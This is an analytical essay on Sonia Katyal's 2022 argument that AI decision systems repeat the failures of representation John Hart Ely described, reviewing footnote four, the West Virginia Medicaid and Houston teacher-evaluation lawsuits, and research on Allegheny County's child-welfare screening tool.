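# Sonia Katyal's 2022 essay "Democracy &amp; Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence"

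## The theory of judicial review behind the essay, 1938 to 1985

Sonia Katyal's *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* examines how courts, or bodies that work like courts, might protect minorities from automated decisions. Katyal, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, published the essay in the Spring 2022 issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. James Manyika edited the issue. She argues that automated systems can disregard minorities in much the way legislatures do, and that both problems call for a similar remedy, independent review. The essay appeared on the research paper server arXiv in January 2026 with a reworded abstract.

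The essay's title and theory both come from *Democracy and Distrust*, a 1980 book by the law professor John Hart Ely, which develops an idea from a 1938 footnote. The idea answers an old complaint about judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws or official acts that violate the constitution. The complaint is that federal judges in the United States, who are unelected and hold office for life, can overturn statutes passed by lawmakers who have to face the voters. In 1962 Alexander Bickel of Yale named this the "counter-majoritarian difficulty", and anyone who wants judges to do more has to deal with it. Ely addressed it by confining judges mostly to cases where representative government has broken down.

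### Footnote four

From the late 1890s to the mid-1930s, the Supreme Court freely struck down economic regulations, including minimum wages, protections for unions and, in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), a limit on bakers' working hours. After it struck down central parts of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, Roosevelt tried to add seats to the Court. From 1937, the justices let such laws stand. *Is Carolene Products Obsolete?* (Strauss, 2010) treats the *Carolene Products* footnote as a response to the question of what judges' job was if they were no longer to second-guess economic laws.

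*United States v. Carolene Products* (1938) was about filled milk, a condensed milk in which vegetable oil replaces the milk fat. Congress had banned it from interstate commerce in 1923 as unhealthy and a fraud on the public. The ban looks to Strauss like a favor to the condensed-milk industry, which faced a cheaper rival. The Court upheld the ban. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that judges should presume that facts support an economic law, and should strike it down only if it could not rest on any rational basis. He attached footnote four to that sentence.

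In the footnote, Stone listed three kinds of law that judges might be slower to presume constitutional. The first was a law that on its face breaches a specific prohibition in the Constitution, such as those in the Bill of Rights. The second was a law that restricts the ways people get bad laws repealed, such as voting, publishing, organizing and assembling. The third was a law directed at religious, national or racial minorities. Stone suggested that "prejudice against discrete and insular minorities" might stop ordinary politics from protecting them, and so might call for a "more searching judicial inquiry".

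Under this theory, losing a vote does not by itself give a group grounds to challenge a law in court. The makers of filled milk lost in Congress, and landlords lose when a city adopts rent control. As Strauss reads the footnote, such losses are a normal part of democracy. To intervene, a court needs some sign that the losers were shut out of the political process.

Katyal makes Stone's footnote firmer than it was. She says Stone "recommended" heightened scrutiny, and she quotes him as writing "When prejudice against discrete and insular minorities may be a special condition". The footnote says "whether", in a sentence that opens by saying the Court need not now enquire into the matter, so Stone left the question open. Only four of the nine justices agreed to the footnote, and the decision in the filled-milk case did not depend on it. The error does little damage to Katyal's argument, since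 later courts did build the doctrine.

### Ely's theory

Stone's concerns do not obviously fit together, because open elections help majorities to rule, and ruling majorities can outvote minorities and take things from them. In *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review*, an article that became part of the book, Ely (1978) argued that both concerns are about participation, since people should have a share both in making political decisions and in what those decisions distribute. He called this approach representation-reinforcing, under which courts should step in mainly when the political process shuts people out or ignores a minority's interests. He compared the judge to a referee, who should intervene when one team is gaining an unfair advantage, but not because the wrong team has scored.

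Ely described two ways for the process to malfunction. In one, the people in power are "choking off the channels of political change" to stay in and keep their rivals out. In Tennessee, for example, the legislature did not redraw its districts for some sixty years after 1901, while people moved to the cities. A city voter's ballot therefore counted for a fraction of a rural voter's. Only the legislature elected under the old map could fix this, so campaigning was unlikely to help. The Supreme Court let federal judges hear such complaints in *Baker v. Carr* (1962), and two years later it required districts of roughly equal population.

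In the other malfunction, everybody votes but a minority still loses systematically because the majority's representatives don't need the minority's support. Suppose an eighth of a town's residents belong to an unpopular group and live in one neighborhood. The council uses everyone's taxes to pave every street except theirs. They vote against the council at every election and lose. The book adds a condition missing from the 1978 article's formula, that the representatives act from hostility or, in the words Katyal quotes, a "prejudiced refusal to recognize commonalities of interest". So a court has to determine both whether the minority keeps losing and why.

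Ely's remedy for the town is virtual representation, the idea that those in power must give people without effective political power the same regard as their own supporters. The phrase has a bad history because British politicians used it to defend taxing the American colonies. They argued that Manchester had no members in Parliament either, yet Parliament looked after it. Daniel Dulany of Maryland replied that a tax on Manchester's non-voters also fell on English voters, which kept it tolerable, whereas a tax on America cost English voters nothing and might even save them money. Ely thought Dulany had identified the mechanism that makes virtual representation work, which is that voters will protect the powerless if the two groups' fates are tied together.

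Ely found early examples of courts doing this. Nineteenth-century justices indicated that a state could tax goods from other states only if it taxed local goods too. They did not cap the rate, but relied on local producers to keep it down. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Court struck down a Maryland tax that fell only on banks without a state charter, chiefly the Bank of the United States, but said that Maryland could tax the Bank's land along with everyone else's. Either tax could ruin the Bank if it rose high enough, but Maryland's landowners would also have to pay the land tax, so they had reason to keep it low.

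Under this method, a court considering the unpaved streets would require the council to apply whatever paving rule it chose to every neighborhood alike. It would not recognize a constitutional right to paving. Katyal describes judges as standing in the place of the minority, which is a looser idea than Ely's. In Ely's version, the majority represents the minority once the court has barred it from treating the minority separately.

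Ely gave three reasons why this kind of review supports democracy, even though judges still overrule elected officials. First, he read the Constitution as overwhelmingly about procedures and structures. Its few attempts to protect a particular value permanently had mostly gone badly, since slavery ended in a war and Prohibition lasted fourteen years. Second, his judges don't claim to know the people's values better than elected representatives do, and check only whether those representatives are representing the people. Third, elected officials are the last people to trust to decide whether they have rigged the system or ignored a minority, while judges can look at it from outside because they need not worry much about keeping their jobs. Ely still expected judges to have to make many judgment calls.

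Scholars still contest the argument from position, which anyone borrowing Ely's theory needs most. In *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, Doerfler and Moyn (2022) challenge both of his assumptions, that judges are better than legislatures at protecting minorities and that they are better at policing the democratic process.

### The rules that courts apply

To sue a government agency, a person needs a recognized legal claim, and "failure of representation" is not one. The Fourteenth Amendment offers two claims that matter for automated decisions.

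Procedural due process is the right to notice, reasons and a fair chance to object before the state takes away a protected interest such as a job or a benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before it cut off their payments. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set the general test, under which a court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision (and how much further safeguards would reduce that risk), and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Ely called this "process writ small" because it concerns single disputes, while his own theory was mainly about how laws get made. Someone who wins a due process claim gets a better procedure, but the agency may follow it and reach the same result.

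Equal protection is the amendment's bar on unjustified unequal treatment by the state. Every law treats some people differently from others, so the outcome of a challenge depends heavily on how closely judges examine the law. They use three levels of review. Most laws need only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, the standard from the filled-milk case, and courts nearly always uphold them. A law that classifies by sex must substantially serve an important aim. A law that classifies by race or national origin gets strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling aim and a law narrowly tailored to it. Footnote four strongly influenced strict scrutiny. *Beyond Carolene Products* (Ackerman 1985) points to a 1973 school-funding case in which the Court listed a history of purposeful unequal treatment and a "position of political powerlessness" when explaining which groups qualify.

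All this concerns laws that classify people openly. A neutral rule can also fall harder on one group, which lawyers call disparate impact. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had failed a verbal test at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Supreme Court held that unequal effects without discriminatory intent do not violate equal protection. Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, it made clear that foreseeing unequal effects is not enough to show intent. Massachusetts gave veterans priority for civil-service jobs, knowing that nearly all of them were men, and the Court upheld the preference because the legislature had not adopted it in order to keep women out. Congress can go further than the Constitution by statute, and has done so in employment law.

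Ely's theory fits the intent rule better than its concern for minorities might suggest. Ely wrote that a constitutional court should examine how a distribution came about, not who ends up with what. This makes his theory hard to rely on for anyone whose only evidence is unequal results. The theory is somewhat broader than the intent rule, though, because he also thought it wrong for officials to leave a group's welfare out of account. They can do that through mere neglect, which does not count as intent under *Feeney*.

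The last rule concerns who can be sued. The Fourteenth Amendment generally restrains only state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a customer had no due process claim against a Pennsylvania electric company that cut off her service without notice or a hearing, even though the state regulated the company heavily and may have guaranteed it a monopoly. The exceptions are narrow. A firm may count as the state if it performs a function that traditionally only government has performed, or if officials compel or join in what it does. The Constitution still binds a public agency that acts on a private firm's calculation, but it usually does not bind the firm.

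### Tribe and Ackerman

Laurence Tribe of Harvard attacked the theory in a 1980 article, *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories*. He argued that a judge cannot identify which losers have been wronged by looking at process alone. Pickpockets are an unpopular minority who do badly in every legislature, and at times Catholics have been one too. A judge who protects Catholics but not pickpockets is relying on a view from outside procedure about what people are entitled to do.

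Ackerman reaches the same conclusion by supposing that "prejudice" just means refusing to listen. Lawyers might come to Congress with a careful argument for reversing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, and most members would brush them off with a catchphrase. Under that definition, these lawyers are victims of prejudice, yet hardly anyone wants the courts to take up their cause.

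Ely himself gave the best reply. He accepted that critics could call fair participation a "value", but said it was the one the Constitution was mostly concerned with, and one that judges could enforce without displacing representative government. When a law burdens an unpopular group, the book tests how well the law fits its stated purpose. A law against burglary burdens people who break into homes and hardly anyone else, so any suspicion of mere hostility disappears. Suspicion grows when a law burdens a group in ways its stated purpose does not explain. This test works well for the unpaved streets, because the council has already decided that paving is good and has no decent reason to stop at one neighborhood. It works less well when people disagree about whether the conduct itself is wrong. Many states still had laws against gay sex in 1980, and a judge could not test their fit without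 first deciding whether moral disapproval is a proper aim. Tribe seems to me to have the stronger argument in such cases.

Ackerman's other objection is empirical. He agrees that officials act unconstitutionally when they keep a minority from voting or organizing, but he argues that for groups that participate fully in politics, being discrete and insular is usually an advantage. He compares two groups, each 12 percent of the population, one living in a close community and the other scattered. Both face the free-rider problem, since each member gains from a lobby whether or not she pays for it. But members of the close-knit group see giving money as part of their identity, and neighbors notice who does not give. Its churches and unions already spread messages and have already tested leaders. If the group also lives in a few places, it may decide the result in 20 or 30 congressional districts.

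Discreteness, which Ackerman takes to mean that outsiders can easily tell who belongs, also helps a group politically, but for a grimmer reason. Black Americans cannot escape racial prejudice by keeping quiet, so their remaining option is to complain and organize. Gay people could hide, though hiding hurt them, and each person who hid was one fewer for the movement. Ackerman concluded that courts worried about unfair bargaining should focus more on "anonymous and diffuse" groups, and he named the poor, women and gay people among those the doctrine served badly.

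A defender of footnote four can answer that organizing does a minority little good if no other group will bargain with it. Ackerman himself describes a congressman who is 20 votes short on a bill his district badly wants. Twenty-five minority members might supply the votes, but he lets the bill die because his voters would never forgive him for asking. Strauss defines an "insular" minority as one with which other groups, out of prejudice, refuse to form coalitions even when they share interests. The Jim Crow South fits that description well. Ackerman doubted that it would fit the future, because the prejudice would have to be so strong and widespread. He could point to the rise in the number of Black House members from two in the early 1950s to 21 in 1984.

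The answer preserves the footnote's wording but makes protection depend on how much prejudice a particular legislature contains. Strauss, who generally defends the footnote, concedes that judges do not seem well equipped to measure the political power of different groups. His definition also does nothing for people who are too scattered to have formed a lobby.

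## What courts decided about secret government algorithms, 2016 to 2018

Katyal's evidence that courts can control automated decisions comes mostly from two lawsuits, one over Medicaid budgets in West Virginia and one over teacher evaluations in Houston. In both, a government agency relied on a proprietary algorithm, a calculation method that a company owns and keeps secret. People who stood to lose care or a job argued that they could not contest a number nobody would explain, and both groups had some success with procedural due process claims. Katyal gives each case about a paragraph and relies on a law review article for the West Virginia case. She is right on the main point, that judges found the secrecy hard to reconcile with due process. But the court records differ from her account on what caused the harm, what the judges ordered and what happened next.

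### Care budgets in West Virginia

West Virginia's Medicaid waiver program pays for care at home or in small group homes for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for an institution. Medicaid is the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes. In *Michael T. v. Bowling* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia described how the waiver program set each member's budget. At the time of the lawsuit, the program had 4,534 places and a waiting list of more than 1,100. Once a year, a contractor, APS Healthcare, interviewed the member, family and case managers and filled in standard questionnaires about what the member could do. It ran the answers through its algorithm, a statistical analysis based partly on the services similar members had used in 2010, then sent the member a letter that gave the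 budget without explaining it.

For several years, APS routinely approved the extra spending when a member's care team drew up a plan that cost more than the budget. In September 2014 the state's Bureau for Medical Services found that the program was overspending and told APS to stop. From then on, any spending above budget needed the bureau's approval. The number of members who got approval for spending above budget fell from 1,962 in 2014 to 466 in 2015.

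Katyal writes that a 27-year-old woman's Medicaid funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000 "when the vendor began using a proprietary algorithm". Those figures are allegations from the plaintiffs' complaint, and Katyal's timing is wrong. According to the plaintiffs, the vendor, APS, had been using the algorithm since about the fall of 2011. The cuts came three years later, after state officials trying to save money turned the algorithm's output into something close to a ceiling on funds. The formula's secrecy made the officials' cuts hard to challenge.

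Katyal adds that the cut made it impossible for the woman, called Tara R. in the court papers, to stay in her family home. She moved to a setting with more intensive support, which costs more, and her budget for fiscal year 2016 was higher than it had been before the cut.

Members of the program sued in July 2015. In September 2016 Judge Thomas Johnston granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that requires plaintiffs to show, among other things, that they are likely to win. He applied the three-part test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The plaintiffs stood to lose care that kept them out of institutions. The risk of error was serious because the algorithm did not use "ascertainable standards". The record did not show which facts it took into account or how heavily it weighted them, and Patricia Nisbet, the state official in charge of home and community services, testified that she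 didn't know. Johnston saw little evidence that clear standards would cost the state more.

The state replied that members could ask for an exception and then appeal. Johnston looked at what happened to people who tried. Some plaintiffs had received denial letters whose only stated reason was that the request would exceed the budget. State hearing officers upheld the denials unless the member's needs had changed after APS set the budget. Nisbet testified that the bureau had won all of these appeals in the 2015–16 fiscal year. The appeals were unlikely to reveal an error in APS's original figure because the hearing officers took that figure as given.

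Katyal quotes the court as finding an "unacceptable risk of arbitrary and 'erroneous deprivation[s]' of due process". Most of those words come from a 2005 Supreme Court dissent by Justice John Paul Stevens, which Johnston cited in support. Johnston's own phrase was "high risk of arbitrary and erroneous benefits determinations", so the misattribution hardly changes the meaning. Her more important errors are presenting a preliminary finding as the court's conclusion and saying that the court faulted the vendor. The defendant was the head of the state health department, and Johnston found that the state's use of the algorithm likely violated due process.

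Johnston's order was also narrow, restoring 2014 funding only to the named plaintiffs whose budgets had since fallen. Two weeks later he certified a class of up to 4,634 people, covering everyone whose budget came from the algorithm. But in *Michael T. v. Crouch* (2017), the same case under a new department head's name, he declined to extend the order to them. The state was about to replace the algorithm and said it could not afford to restore thousands of old budgets as well. The plaintiffs estimated in the summer of 2018 that about 92 percent of class members were still receiving benefits under the old system, nearly two years after he had found it probably unconstitutional.

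### The formula that replaced the algorithm

Katyal's account ends at the injunction and omits the replacement, which is the best evidence in either case of what a due process claim can achieve. The state hired a consulting firm, the Lewin Group, to analyze its 2016 spending on each member. Lewin used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each characteristic adds to the total, and settled on five characteristics: where the member lives, two kinds of problem behavior, motor skills, and personal living skills. The state turned the results into a table of base budgets and a table of add-ons, and said it would publish both.

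In *Michael T. v. Crouch* (2018), his March ruling on whether to lift the injunction, Johnston gave the example of a member who lives with family, has "extremely serious" outward behavior problems, and is at level 4 for motor skills. The base budget for someone living with family is $38,283 to $44,231. The behavior problems add $4,287 and the motor skills level adds $5,836, for a total range of $48,406 to $54,354. The member may spend up to the top figure.

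The state's lawyers had worked through the same example in their brief and calculated $47,087 to $53,035. Johnston pointed out in a footnote that they had used the add-on for a milder grade of behavior, which made the budget $1,319 too low. He could correct them because he had the tables. Under the old system, even Nisbet could not have done so because she did not know the variables or their weights.

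The state also changed its budget letters to explain the figure and let members check the answers behind it. A panel of at least three people, including one with medical training, could approve extra services that a member needed to avoid a heightened risk of going into an institution. Johnston noted that the record did not show how assessment scores translated into the four levels of motor skills, and the plaintiffs complained that they could not tell where "moderately serious" behavior ended and "very serious" began. But Johnston thought members could still work out enough of the formula to challenge a mistake.

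Members could check their budgets but could still lose money. Under the new rules, a budget could fall up to 20 percent below the member's 2016 spending, and the state expected 6.8 percent of members to reach that limit. The state also capped increases at 20 percent, which would hold down the budgets of 35.2 percent of members.

The plaintiffs objected to this baseline with good reason, because by 2016 the state had been refusing extra spending for more than a year. A formula fitted to that year's spending would carry the effects of those refusals forward. Johnston answered that the state planned to recalculate the budgets every few years. This only partly answers the objection, because members' later spending will depend on the budgets they have been given.

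The plaintiffs also argued that the new system would lower budgets across the board. Johnston wrote that this could not be the focus, "regardless of its truth", because due process here concerned the state's procedures and not the substance of its decisions. He let the injunction expire for each plaintiff at an upcoming annual renewal. In September 2018, in a second *Michael T. v. Crouch* (2018) ruling, he dismissed the case as moot because the state had abandoned the old system and was not going to bring it back, so the court never issued a final ruling on the secret algorithm. He left open whether the new system was lawful, since no member had yet both received a budget under it and used up the ways to ask for more. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Michael T. v. Bowling*, the two sides settled the legal fees privately and the case closed in August 2019.

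### Teacher scores in Houston

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston school district began rating teachers by their students' test results, using the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS) from the software company SAS. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas outlined the scoring in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The software compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average for that grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is, to get an index that it sorted into five ratings. The ratings were "well above" for an index of 2 or more, "above" from 1 up to 2, "no detectable difference" from −1 up to 1, "below" from −2 up to −1, and "well below" for anything under −2.

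If a teacher's students fall 3 points short of average growth and the standard error is 2 points, the index is −1.5 and the rating is "below". If the standard error is 1 point, the same shortfall gives an index of −3 and a rating of "well below". The teachers' expert witness said there was no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01, though the two scores received different ratings.

Teachers could lose their jobs because of these ratings. Student results initially made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and 30 percent in 2014–15. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

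Nobody outside SAS could check a score, because SAS kept its code and methods secret from both the district and the teachers. The district neither audited the scores nor paid anyone else to, and it conceded that a teacher could not reproduce a score. The teachers' expert could not reproduce one either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would have.

Correcting a known mistake was hard too. The district told teachers that changing one teacher's information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. The scores depended on comparisons, so an error in one teacher's data could affect other teachers' scores. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith called this a "house-of-cards fragility". A teacher who wanted to verify one score therefore needed the data behind all of them.

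Smith relied on a 1982 federal appeals court decision about two air traffic controllers, whom the government had fired after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples had since been destroyed. The court ruled that due process required a chance for the controllers to run their own tests, even though they knew the lab's general methods and could question its director. Smith thought the teachers' position was at least as strong, because drug tests were routine and well accepted, while experts still disagreed about value-added scores.

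The district argued that teachers had no right to reproduce their scores "down to the last decimal point". Smith replied that the scores had two decimal places and that a hundredth of a point could change a rating. The district also said that a hearing officer could disregard the score. Smith wrote that this claim "beggars belief", given the district's own targets for removing low scorers.

### The claims the teachers lost

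The district asked Smith for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. He let the procedural due process claim go ahead but ruled for the district on the other three claims.

Two of the teachers' claims fell under substantive due process, which asks whether a policy is irrational or too vague, regardless of the procedures that accompany it. The teachers said EVAAS was volatile and biased against people who taught certain kinds of classes. Smith accepted these criticisms for the sake of argument but still ruled against the teachers, because governments may use "blunt tools" that work only a little. One of the teachers' experts had also agreed that fairly good evidence linked the scores to teachers' effect on test results. The vagueness claim failed because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score, even if they could not verify the score.

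In their third claim, for equal protection, the teachers alleged that supervisors had to align their classroom ratings with the EVAAS scores. Smith didn't see how this classified anyone, and held that EVAAS was rational enough in any case.

He had treated a score as accurate if SAS applied its own method correctly to the right data. The teachers had a constitutional claim to check this, but whether the method measured good teaching was a separate question that was largely up to the district.

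Even so, the result was unusual. Paige and Amrein-Beardsley (2020) note in *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit* that federal challenges to value-added models had failed until then. Audrey Amrein-Beardsley had testified as an expert for the teachers.

Katyal overstates the victory. She writes that the court "ruled against adopting use of the software", but Smith had let only one claim proceed, and the district had already dropped its SAS contract in 2016. The case continued because voluntarily stopping a practice does not automatically end a lawsuit, and the district admitted it was still considering value-added models, including EVAAS.

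Katyal also says that the system led to the "dismissal of twelve teachers". The union's president had identified twelve members who he said lost their contracts over low scores. All of them resigned, retired or moved to other posts without termination proceedings. That didn't defeat their claim, since a teacher who resigns to avoid being fired can still have one. Katyal also quotes the phrase "meaningfully verify" and attributes the point to experts with access to the source code, but the phrase does not appear in Smith's ruling.

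Katyal quotes Smith as writing that when an agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on secret algorithms, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". Her most important omission is the rest of his sentence, "while leaving the trade secrets intact." Those words limit how much the case helps critics of secrecy. Under Smith's reasoning, a court could stop the district from firing people over scores they can't check, but it would not make SAS reveal its code, so the public might never learn how the scores worked.

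The two sides settled in October 2017. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for termination. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement* stated the condition more exactly: the district may not use a score to terminate a teacher as long as the teacher cannot independently test or challenge it. Scores that teachers could check would still be allowed, but the union's local president said the settlement in practice ended the use of value-added scores for firing, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

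### Who these claims protect

Procedural due process claims temporarily restored the old funding of some Medicaid recipients in West Virginia and led the state to adopt a formula that people could check. In Houston, they led the school district to stop firing teachers over scores the teachers could not test. But only people with a protected interest have such a claim, as the Medicaid recipients did in their benefits and the teachers did in their contracts. In 2016, in a dispute over another SAS value-added model, a federal court in Tennessee held that teachers had no protected interest in performance bonuses. Houston had also used EVAAS for bonuses, according to AFT. Under the Tennessee court's reasoning, a teacher who lost only a bonus would have had no due process claim, even if the calculation was secret.

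The cases also offer little support for Katyal's argument about minorities. The Houston teachers did not base their equal protection claim on race, sex or any other protected characteristic. They did say the scores disadvantaged some teachers, including, as Loewus reported, those who taught students still learning English. The settlement would allow such scores if teachers could check the calculation.

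The West Virginia case came closer to the question of group inequality, because the plaintiffs claimed discrimination under two federal disability laws. Judge Johnston refused to dismiss those claims in September 2016, but he still had not decided them when he dismissed the case two years later.

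## The essay's argument that AI repeats the failures Ely described, 2022

Since neither lawsuit established that an algorithm had mistreated a minority, Katyal supports that claim with a comparison between the data behind an AI system and the voters behind a legislature. She thinks certain AI systems "almost perfectly" replicate the dangers that worried Stone and Ely. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

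1. Developers train AI systems on data that can include too few members of a minority, or too many.
2. The data often record past decisions, so past discrimination shapes the predictions.
3. Privatization, prediction and automation hide the results and put them beyond the usual checks.
4. AI can therefore expose minorities to the majority control that Ely feared, and it needs its own version of representation-reinforcement.

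### How data can disadvantage a minority

Most of the essay's material on bias comes from *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which Katyal published in the *UCLA Law Review* in 2019. Some passages reappear almost word for word. But the essay leaves out most of the article's examples, which makes the types of bias hard to follow.

In machine learning, a program finds patterns in past examples and uses them to predict new cases. Katyal calls this "inherently regressive". Following the researchers Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, she distinguishes data that describe the world inaccurately from data that accurately describe an unfair world. The 2019 article illustrates the first problem with a beauty contest judged by AI. The contest drew 6,000 entries from over a hundred countries, and nearly all of the 44 winners were white, mainly because the training data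 included too few people of color. More photographs of people of color might have fixed that. To illustrate the second problem, Katyal imagines an industry that systematically promoted men. A program trained on its promotion records could learn to favor men, and more records from the same industry would not help.

Katyal also sorts bias by where it enters a system:

- **Input bias** occurs when the source data lack certain kinds of information.
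- **Training bias** comes from how people categorize the data. Amazon made a mistake of this sort in 2009, when it wrongly classed nearly 57,000 gay-friendly books as "adult" and so dropped them from its sales lists.
- **Programming bias** develops as a system learns from new data or from its users. Twitter users turned a Microsoft chatbot into a white supremacist in less than a day.

Developers can add errors of their own when they choose which features a model uses and how to weigh different mistakes.

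A model's overall accuracy can also hide its errors about a small group. The 2019 article warns that a model with 85 percent accuracy could be wrong about every Black person it scores. If 13 percent of the people are Black, the model would reach 85 percent by being right about roughly 98 percent of everyone else.

Too much data can hurt a group as well. Police who patrol a neighborhood heavily record more of its crime, and a program trained on their arrest records will then send them back there. In Chicago, an algorithm helped put a 22-year-old Black man on a list of about 400 people it rated most likely to be involved in violence. A police commander went to his home to warn him against committing further crimes, though the man had no violent record.

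In 2019 Katyal wrote that "bad data" can perpetuate inequalities through machine learning. The essay reuses the sentence but begins it with "unrepresentative data", a small edit that greatly strengthens this material's connection to Ely.

### Privatization, prediction and automation

Katyal uses "privatization" to mean the growing role of contractors in government decisions. Contractors can hold wide authority over people in public programs even where officials decide who is eligible, and can claim their formulas as trade secrets. "Prediction" means using AI to forecast what people will do, in fields from criminal justice to marketing. Automation makes each decision cheaper, but it can leave people without notice, reasons or a way to object.

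Katyal argues that these trends make one another worse. A person may lose a benefit because of a forecast, and the agency may be unable to explain the decision since a company owns the formula. People can be "governed by biased decisions and never realize it". The West Virginia case supports much of this, although state officials there made the cuts.

In 2019, Katyal had responded to the same worries by turning to companies. She argued that it was a mistake to look only to the state, because legislators were reluctant to act, and she proposed codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. The 2022 essay instead proposes outside review modeled on the courts, and it does not explain the change.

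### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Katyal's main example of racial disparity is a tool that, she says, determined which families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, needed "child welfare assistance". She takes the example from the law professor Aziz Huq's *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State* (2020). She argues that Black families were likely to be overrepresented in the tool's data because they were reported more often, sometimes for things as minor as a missed doctor's appointment.

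The tool helps decide whether the county investigates a family. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) described how it works in a review of the research. When somebody reports suspected neglect, a call screener runs the tool, which uses government records to produce a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the estimated chance that a judge will order a child's removal from the home within two years. At 18 or above, the default is to investigate if a child under 16 lives in the home. At 12 or below, the default is to dismiss the report if every child is at least 7. Supervisors regularly override both defaults, and the investigators never see the score. Reports of abuse, as state law defines it, lead to an investigation whatever the score.

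The example also fits poorly with Katyal's account of privatization. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool as the product of a public-academic partnership, and the tool's developers published the variables in the first version. Even so, the county's review cites interviews with screeners who did not know what data went into a score or how the tool weighted the data.

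Katyal is right about the data. Black people make up 13.5 percent of the county's population, but over half of the reports involve a Black child, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Whether the tool makes the disparity worse depends on what the tool is compared with.

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions in the tool's first two years with a hypothetical policy of following the scores automatically, which meant investigating at 15 or above. After the county sent corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the analysis. These are the shares of children whose cases went to investigation:

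| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Scores alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Automatic decisions would have more than doubled the gap, which supports Katyal's fear of automation. But the county has never used the tool that way, and the gap stayed about the same while workers made the decisions.

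Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer period, 2010 to 2020, and found a clearer improvement. They calculated the scores that earlier reports would have received, then compared the racial gap before and after the tool's introduction in August 2016. Before then, reports involving Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and 6 points more likely when risk scores were equal. The tool cut the 11-point gap by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk reports.

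They also looked at removals from the home within three months. For this outcome they could use abuse reports as a comparison group, because the tool did not affect whether the county investigated them. The racial gap in removals fell by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent. The county's 2024 review, citing an earlier version of the research, had put the reduction at 73 percent. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built the tool, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

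In the best-designed study, *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomized workers' access to a similar tool's scores in Larimer County, Colorado. Access reduced investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points, but the estimate is imprecise because only about 4 percent of the children in the county's system were Black.

Workers' discretion seems to matter a good deal. In Allegheny's first year with the tool, a glitch displayed some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, found that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores and did not seem to treat recommendations differently by race. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers ignored middling scores and seldom changed a decision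 to match a score.

On this evidence, the tool as the county uses it has probably not widened the racial gap in investigations, and may have narrowed it. But Katyal's point about past decisions applies here because the tool predicts removals, which caseworkers and a judge decide. If they have been too quick to remove Black children, the tool will give Black children higher scores and still look accurate. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that wrongly investigated and wrongly dismissed cases both became rarer for Black and white children, but they used later removals to define those errors, so the same problem affects that finding.

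Race is only one possible disparity. Haim (2026) describes the research on child protection algorithms as mixed, with some studies finding heightened surveillance of low-income families. In late October 2026, the county's page on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool still described it as in use.

### Representation in data and in politics

Katyal's comparison with Ely depends on two meanings of "representation". A group is represented statistically if the data include enough of its members to describe it accurately, and politically if it has some say over what happens to it. Black families in Allegheny County are heavily present in the data, but this gives them no control over the tool. The county's review describes discussion groups in which 35 people, including parents, mostly objected to such tools and wanted affected families to have more say in decisions about them. Better data could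 make the families' scores more accurate without giving them more say.

Katyal's best reply is that Ely's virtual representation depended on tying the majority's interests to the minority's, so it did not require the minority to have power either. Her 2019 article describes a failure of this kind, in which Google may ignore a minority's understanding of a search term because it earns little from it. A company that cares only about overall accuracy can neglect a small group for much the same reason that a town council can neglect voters it doesn't need. This is a better parallel with Ely than the one about datasets, but the essay leaves it out.

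Ely's remedy of one rule for everyone is harder to apply to AI, because Allegheny County already uses one formula for every family reported for neglect. Katyal could answer that the formula relies partly on records of public services, which richer families use less. The tool would then do little harm to most voters, just as English voters paid nothing when Parliament taxed America, so using the same formula for everyone would not align their interests with those of the families it harms most.

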